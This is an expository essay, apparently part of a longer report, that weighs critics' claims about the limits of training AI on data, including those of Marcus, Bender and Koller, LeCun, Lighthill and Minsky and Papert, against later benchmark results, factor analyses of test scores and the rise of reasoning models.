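The new proofs count against the claim of van Rooij and colleagues that machine learning can produce only decoys of abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving. They do not contradict the narrower Ingenia theorem, because they do not affect Hirahara's result and proving the Riemann hypothesis is not typical human behaviour. The proofs also count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim about sequences absent from the training material, because nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that mathematics,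 unlike ordinary life, follows strict rules.

How people know that the proof is correct matters for the syllogism argument. If one line in a thousand were wrong, the proof's 17 million lines would contain about 17,000 errors. Lean checked every line using rules that its programmers wrote by hand rather than rules learned from data, so Dong and colleagues can fairly say that the certainty comes from symbolic logic. But Lean could not have found the proof by itself. Claude, which had learned from data, did much of that work with an expert's guidance, and it could propose any number of faulty steps because Lean would reject them. A network that never reaches certainty alone can thus be part of a system that does, in any field where someone can write down exact rules for checking the answer.

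## Whether the candidate causes are one

Sceptics of learning from data may be describing the same obstacle in different terms. Pearl writes about interventions, Marcus about symbols and van Rooij about intractable problems, but all three conclude that fitting examples is not enough. Guerzhoy has restated many such arguments about language models in terms of the theory of computation, which makes them easier to compare.

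### Five kinds of limit

| Alleged limit | What it means for human-level language | An argument of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof |
| Intractable | A program can produce it, but only by taking impossibly long | Fodor's argument from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an event leaves unchanged |
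| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but no feasible amount of data leads a language model to it | The Ingenia theorem |
| Not representable | No setting of a language model's weights produces it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together phrases they have seen |
| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation | The claim that text alone cannot, even in principle, teach meaning |

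Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments belong in the "unlearnable" row, including some that seem to make a stronger claim. LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether it could learn one from text. Guerzhoy treats Pearl's argument about interventions the same way. Another example is the 2020 argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that probably no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums.

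Some of this agreement comes from the sorting rule. When a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy by default classes the claim as one about learning, because theorems show that large enough networks can represent almost anything. The row also contains arguments that reach "unlearnable" for different reasons and call for different remedies. A network trained on too little text in a rare language needs more of it, while one that cannot tell a cause from a correlation may need a different kind of data.

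### The case for one root

A more ambitious way to unite the candidates starts from underdetermination. The examples leave several rules open, the learner's inductive bias selects one, and it selects the wrong one. Bayes' rule shows how much could follow from this:

odds on the right rule after training = odds before × (probability of the examples under the right rule / their probability under the wrong rule)

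An example on which the two rules agree leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that a learner starts at 1,000 to 1 against the right rule, and that each example on which the rules disagree doubles the odds in its favour. Ten of these telling examples make the odds about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Networks don't literally calculate like this, but the arithmetic connects all six candidates:

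- Missing built-in assumptions. These affect the starting odds. A network that shares one weight across all positions starts out favouring rules that treat every digit alike.
- Needing too many examples. If one example in 500 is telling, a learner has to see about 10,000 to meet twenty of them.
- Learning shortcuts. The wrong rule disagrees with the right one on only 0.2% of an ordinary test, so the score hardly reveals which rule the network follows.
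- The training task. "Write what usually comes next" and "write what is true" agree on most text, so practice at prediction does little to separate them.
- Watching without intervening. If a hidden factor could account for a correlation, the observations may include no telling examples at all, and collecting more of them never moves the odds.
- Learning that stops after training. A user's correction may be a telling example, but it arrives too late to change the weights.

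### A root that also feeds the successes

But this account fits successes equally well. The examples for Chollet's digit network also left nearly every rule open, and the network succeeded because its initial biases happened to suit digits. Having many rules left open may be necessary for failure, but it doesn't explain why learning from data fails in some cases and succeeds in others.

Inductive bias can help explain successes in the history of AI as well as failures. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) study the two periods, in the 1970s and around 1990, when funding and confidence in AI collapsed. They sort the technical obstacles into limits on what a system could represent, on the computation it needed and on what its data could guarantee. In their scheme, a research programme is in danger when at least two of these limits apply at once, and they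 explicitly reject a single cause. They credit the inductive bias of gradient descent with getting round one limit that classical theory had suggested, that very flexible networks would need unrealistic amounts of data.

One of their examples is a failure in which the data left nothing open. A single-layer perceptron with two inputs answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Suppose it should say "yes" when exactly one input is 1. The four possible cases require

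b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, which contradicts the last condition. Even a perceptron trained on all four cases therefore gets at least one wrong, so more data would not help. Adding a second layer solves the problem.

The shortfalls have several causes that share a logical form. The proposed single root has two parts, but only the second, a bias that selects a bad rule, distinguishes failures from successes, and that bias differs from case to case. One network is biased toward whichever signal is strongest, another toward common phrases, and Marcus's network ended every number with 0. Correcting one of these biases usually leaves the others in place. Convolution, for instance, stops a network from classifying shapes by location but doesn't affect whether a chatbot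 invents a birthday.

### Do scores rise together?

Test scores offer another way to look for a common cause. If one fault lay behind most shortfalls, models with less of it should do better at nearly everything. Researchers check this with methods borrowed from intelligence testing. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component accounts for

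share of variation = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 base models on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. Later studies mostly found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% on twelve tests whose average correlation was 0.79. If every pair of those tests correlated at exactly 0.79, the first component would account for 81%, so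 a large first component is mainly another way of reporting that scores rise together.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different result with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Together these explained 82% of the variation, and the largest explained only 33%. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the three factors correlate with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, and the method divides shared variation among them. The three-factor model also fitted the data rather poorly. Language models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If that training caused both differences, it reduced one shortfall and increased another.

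A single score also omits some information about how models differ. Zhu predicted models' results on tests of paid or practical work from their results on the other tests. An overall average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, and the average did better than the three factors under a different family of prediction methods, which fitted less well.

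### Growing up together

Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Model scores on different tests could likewise rise together because newer models do better on all of them. Suppose that release date accounts for half the variation in scores on each of twelve tests, and that the tests have nothing else in common. Any two of them will then correlate at √½ × √½ = 0.5, and the first principal component will account for 54% of the variation even though no general ability exists.

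Later models usually have more computing power, better data and more refined training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that models learn from overlapping web text and that companies work to raise their scores on known tests. Human intelligence testing has no close equivalent, because people are not designed to outscore earlier test-takers. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, but warns that including models from widely separated years raises such correlations.

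Controlling for model size or release date has reduced the correlations between test scores but not eliminated them. When Kearns (2026) controlled for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu controlled for release date, the largest factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for that drop includes zero. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. In that sense, too little compute is a common cause of low scores, but this gives little support to critics of learning from data, because the remedy is to use the same method with more compute.

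Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The paper finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second component of the scores. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 did especially well on tasks that involved using software but less well on vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that Anthropic's work on coding agents had not automatically made the models great at mathematics.

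These studies all compare models with other models, but the shortfalls are defined by comparison with people. A fault that every model has to the same degree, such as weights that stay fixed, creates no differences between models, so it cannot appear as a component. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added people to the comparison and found that a single scale no longer worked. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI's and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The lab used four scales instead, though it had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test and had to add assumptions to get a single answer from its calculations.

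### What training to reason changed

Correlations can't show what would happen if someone removed a suspected cause. The closest thing to a large experiment is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Developers probably also moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so the difference may not be due to the training alone.

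Several shortfalls shrank together. Models became much better at ARC-AGI-1's unfamiliar puzzles, o1 lost most of its disadvantage on rare tasks, and DeepSeek's R1 counted letters that V3 had miscounted. In each case the question contained the necessary information, and the model had to combine it in several steps. Answering without enough intermediate steps therefore looks like a common cause of a limited group of failures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the faster progress it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, and may not extend to other work.

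Reasoning models reduced the need for data only a little. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on three science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times the pretraining compute. If developers had divided that increase equally between model size and text, they would have needed about three times as much text (√10). A threefold reduction is small compared with a gap of thousands of times, and reasoning models also need a great deal of additional practice.

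Longer reasoning helps least when the necessary information is missing. It cannot recover a stranger's birthday that never appeared in the training text, or reveal a hidden coin from observations alone. Models that reason at length still differ widely in how often they guess.

If reasoning training had removed one general fault, scores on different tests should have kept rising together. Krakauer reports that on four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But the later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities had begun to separate. In Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, the share was higher, at nearly 80%.

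Learning from practice improved at a different time. Almost two years after the first reasoning models, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still reported little evidence of such learning in its board-game test. Clear gains came only in autumn 2026, and may have been due to a delayed effect of training to reason or to some other change.

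## Whether the failures were foreseen and whether they lasted

If learning from data falls short for a reason people could have known in advance, critics who understood it should have predicted the failures well. Critics have made predictions since at least 1969, many specific enough to check.

### Two early verdicts

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about networks with a single layer of trained weights. In such a network, fixed units each receive some of the inputs, and one trained unit adds up their weighted outputs. One theorem shows that the network can compute parity, meaning whether the number of active inputs is odd, only if at least one fixed unit receives every input.

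The proof assumes that each unit depends on at most k of the n inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are active, so averaging a working network over every reordering of its inputs gives another working network, whose total depends only on the number of active inputs, m. That total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be positive when m is odd and negative when m is even, so it changes sign n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n. The two-input perceptron that could not output "yes" only when exactly one input was 1 is the case where n = 2 and k = 1.

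A network with more layers can compute parity without a unit that examines every input. It can find the parity of each pair of inputs, then of each pair of results, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight inputs. But nobody in 1969 had a good way to train such a network. Minsky and Papert wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", meaning the extension to more layers, and called testing that judgment an important research problem.

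O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls Minsky and Papert's judgment that extending perceptrons to multiple layers would be sterile "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That seems harsh, given that they presented it as an intuition and invited others to test it. But in 1988, after other researchers had trained multilayer networks, they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. Their theorems about perceptrons are still true, but their forecasts about deeper networks did not follow from those theorems and turned out to be wrong.

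The second verdict came from the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, who surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from researchers, he traced the field's disappointments to "one rather general cause", which was that researchers had not recognized the implications of the combinatorial explosion. If a program answers questions by chaining ten facts together, it has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible chains to try when it stores 100 facts. When it stores 1,000 facts it has 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many.

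Lighthill thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and that a machine could learn to recognize speech only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. The best chess programs played like experienced club amateurs. He believed programs worked only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem, a view nearly the opposite of Sutton's bitter lesson. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

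Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the year 2000, and no general-purpose program had arrived by then. He was badly wrong about handwriting, since recognizing handwritten digits is now a textbook exercise. The combinatorial explosion defeats programs that try the combinations one after another. Gradient descent does not try them this way, and the computation for each step grows only in proportion to the number of weights. So Lighthill had identified a real common cause of many failures, but it applied to a particular way of writing programs.

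### Marcus's ten limits

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's 2018 list of limits contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the networks of its day and isn't a forecast. Marcus did make a forecast when he concluded that reaching general intelligence would require other techniques as well.

Marcus had already made a more impressive prediction in 2012, when deep learning was just becoming popular. He wrote in the New Yorker that the technique had no way to represent causes, would probably have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling", and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences. Researchers could still easily demonstrate all three problems in 2018.

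| Limit | Grounds given in 2018 | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People can use the word "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) after one definition, but networks work best with thousands of examples or more | Stands for training, though a trained model can use a new word after one definition |
| Transfers little to new situations | Misleading sentences added to a passage cut the average score of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36% | Much weaker, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people |
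| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words, without main and subordinate clauses | Largely gone in practice, since models write long programs and proofs with parts nested inside parts |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Systems could find an answer stated in a passage but had little success combining it with background knowledge | Largely gone when the facts are in the input, less so when a model must combine facts stored in its weights |
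| Is opaque | Nobody could say what millions of individual weights stood for | Stands, although a written chain of thought can show some of the steps |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Networks had to learn physics from pixels, and no training set covered questions like "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" | Narrower, since text supplies the knowledge, but models of 2025 still failed to apply Newton's law to new data |
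| Cannot tell cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but neither causes the other | Stands for networks trained only on passive records; language models also read about experiments |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, did well at first and then missed the 2013 peak | Stands in part, since fixed weights go out of date, but retraining and document search help |
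| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Networks mistook a parking sign with stickers for a refrigerator and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Stands in part, since models still invent facts, at very different rates |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Engineers could not guarantee that a system would work on new kinds of data | Stands in part, except where software can check the output |

Poor transfer, trouble with hierarchy and weak inference are largely no longer limits. The need for data and the opacity remain much as Marcus described them, and the other five limits hold in a narrower form. The claims about what networks could do have generally held up less well than those about what training requires and what engineers can guarantee.

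Marcus also suggested that networks' need for so much data, the ease of fooling them, their weak inference and their poor transfer share one cause, which is that networks generalize between their training examples but not beyond them. His evidence included the copying network that ended every number with 0. If he was right, all four problems should have shrunk together, but inference and transfer have improved enormously while training still takes far more text than a person reads.

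Marcus could reply that developers never solved the problem and only widened the training distribution, so fewer questions now fall outside it. That would explain why models still need so much data, and it agrees with Patel's account of recent progress. It fits less well with the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which their designers deliberately made unlike the public ones. Unless someone can say in advance which tasks fall outside the training distribution, any success can be attributed to wider coverage.

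### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument about what text leaves out. They define meaning as the link between a piece of language and what somebody intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn that link.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. They expect that the octopus could keep up small talk, but that a practical question would eventually expose it. They add two tests without the octopus, one on computer programs and one on photographs.

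| Task | What Bender and Koller expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange small talk | Success, because the replies only need to be coherent | Chatbots do this well |
| Comment on A's new coconut catapult | A vague "Cool idea, great job!", because the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to | Chatbots can discuss such a design in detail |
| Help A fight off a bear with some sticks | Failure; GPT-2 suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store | Chatbots give sensible advice |
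| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Failure by any pure language model; GPT-2's answers included "seven" and "six" | GPT-3 could do such sums the same year |
| Work out what a Java program does after training only on code | Failure, because the code does not show what goes in and what comes out | Models can often work out a short program's output, and coding agents can run the program |
| Count the jumping dogs in a photograph after training on text and on photographs, with nothing linking the two | Failure, for lack of the link | Chatbots can answer, but developers trained them on linked pictures and text |

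How many of these count as predictions is debatable. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument about meaning does not by itself predict how a model will do on tasks done entirely in language. *To Dissect an Octopus* similarly describes the scenarios as illustrative, not diagnostic. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes Bender and Koller to mean that the octopus would give inadequate answers about things it had never perceived, and their appendix supports this reading. After GPT-2 failed at the sum, they wrote there that the problem was beyond it "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

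The sum is the clearest test because GPT-3 had trained only on predicting text. Most of the other successes are weaker evidence. Bender and Koller said their argument did not cover models trained on tasks beyond predicting text, and developers have also trained today's chatbots on human ratings and often on pictures. Bender and Koller also accepted that published Java code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what the code means.

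Bender and Koller were less willing to accept that the amount of text could matter. They argued that however long the octopus listened, people would keep talking about new things, and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That would be true if memorizing were the only way to predict. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who began without knowing why the planets moved as they did and still worked it out, partly by preferring simple theories. An octopus might notice that certain words come up at high tide, guess that they concern the tides, and use that guess to interpret other words. Guerzhoy adds that the octopus, unlike an astronomer, cannot influence which observations it gets, which may affect how fast it learns.

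The photograph test may also be less hopeless than it looked. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text and on images arrange their concepts in similar ways. Each network represents an item as a list of numbers, and a linear formula can turn the lists for words into the lists for matching pictures. But if finding the formula takes labelled examples, those examples supply part of the link that the test was meant to withhold.

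Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict their claim that text alone cannot teach meaning. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences, and the result would be for these to become as accurate as systems trained on translations. But Bender and Koller added that accurate translation might not require understanding, so no success at translation could refute their argument.

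### What no text explains

Yann LeCun made a similar claim with a simpler example. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everybody knows the object will move too, but LeCun believed no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. Their training text may have included LeCun's example, which was public by then, but they could also answer many variations he had not described.

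LeCun's broader position, that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works, is harder to judge because it includes no specific task that a text-trained system must fail. Evidence from inside networks is mixed. The Othello network formed a usable representation of the board, but the orbits network did not find Newton's law. The best support for his view comes from physical work, where a system must react to forces and positions that people rarely describe in words.

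### How the failures disappeared

Some failures went away when developers trained larger models on more text. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example, and it counts directly against Bender and Koller's argument that the quantity of text was irrelevant.

Other failures went away when developers changed the training. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words by practising on many small artificial languages, and training to reason nearly removed the difference in performance between common and rare ciphers that McCoy and colleagues had predicted. In other cases, people added tools or memory. A model that can run a program no longer has to do long multiplication itself, and GPT-6 Astra did far better at unfamiliar games when the software around it preserved its reasoning.

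Critics had often asked for changes like these. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with programs that manipulate symbols. The Riemann proof is a good example of this combination, since Claude helped to find it and Lean checked it using hand-written rules. Anyone who said that networks would need symbolic software to be completely reliable in mathematics was right.

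It is less clear that Marcus was right about why the failures occurred. He expected symbolic systems to provide the inference and abstraction that networks lacked, and he favoured building operations like those of a microprocessor into the networks themselves. Instead, networks learned to write programs and proofs, and symbolic software mostly ran or checked them. This supports his call for hybrid systems but not his low estimate of what the networks in them could do.

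Changes in training give critics even less support against learning from data in general, because reinforcement learning and practice on artificial languages both fit a system's behaviour to examples or feedback. These changes support only the narrower objection to next-word prediction.

One of Marcus's judgments about training was specific enough to check. In 2018 LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were recommending unsupervised learning, which doesn't need human labels. LeCun's version had a network predict the next frame of a film. Marcus thought such methods were useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Pretraining on text, which applies the same idea to words, became the foundation for systems that are good at open-ended inference. But Marcus was right that systems trained this way would still need a lot of data and be hard to interpret.

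### Fast gains and lasting gaps

How long a failure appears to last also depends on when it is measured. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

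A critic who cited the index in October 2025 as proof that AI was almost useless for complete pieces of paid work would have been badly out of date thirteen months later. ARC-AGI-3's organizers made a similar mistake when they expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people. But even the best agent still falls short on nearly three projects in five, and the index covers only work that people can deliver by computer.

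In 2018, Marcus proposed a set of challenges for AI. He wanted systems that could answer open-ended questions about a film or a text, reason about school science, and apply what they learned in one game to another. He also wanted a robot that could put up a tent or assemble furniture from instructions without vast amounts of trial and error. AI systems now handle questions about texts and science problems far beyond school level, and they can learn new games quickly, although that is not quite the same as transferring skill between games. Robots are much further behind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed household work among the abilities still missing.

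Other gaps have lasted because they concern how systems learn rather than what they can eventually do. A model still needs far more text than a child hears, and its weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. Critics were early and correct in identifying the need for so much text, but this need has not stopped systems from acquiring many of the abilities that critics thought it would rule out.

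### Predicting successes as well

Somebody who predicts that every system will fail at everything will foresee every failure. To learn whether a critic knows something, we also have to look at the systems that succeeded. One measure is

weight of a prediction of failure = P(critic predicts failure, if the system will fail) / P(critic predicts failure, if it will succeed)

Suppose a critic predicts failure for 90% of the tasks that systems will fail and 30% of those they will master. The ratio of these rates is 3, so a prediction of failure from that critic should triple the odds of failure. For a critic who always predicts failure, the ratio is 1 and the predictions carry no information. Nobody has a complete list of what the critics predicted, so their actual ratios are unknown. Published tests at least let others try the same questions on later models. Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing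 GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, for example, records the results of 157 tests from August 2020, along with the settings.

Optimists should face the same test, and their record is poor too. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and that a 2016 headline promised ten million self-driving cars by 2020. Mitchell blames such overconfidence on four fallacies:

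1. Treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.
2. Assuming that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, and that what is hard for people will be hard for machines.
3. Giving programs and tests the names of human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then taking the names literally.
4. Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

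Mitchell's warning that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, has held up well in one respect, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before robots could reliably tidy a house. But she also listed conversation among the easy human activities that are hardest for machines, and chatbots now converse fluently. Her warning about names is still good advice for anyone reading test scores.

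The other two have held up less well. One of Mitchell's examples of the first fallacy was a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". She quoted a remark likening such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Developers have since built much more general systems by extending GPT-3's method, so the description now looks reasonable. Those systems also do a great deal of intellectual work without a body. Mitchell had not predicted that this would be impossible, and she reported that researchers disagreed about whether more layers and data would be enough for understanding.

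Several critics also predicted successes. Lighthill expected substantial progress in specialized automation, and Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. Marcus also explained why success would vary by field. He wrote that deep learning should work best where the rules never change, as in the board game Go, and less well in politics and economics. Programming and mathematics have fixed rules, and AI has advanced faster there than in management or negotiation. However, Marcus did not name either as a likely success, and in 2018 he thought deep learning lacked logical inference, among other things.
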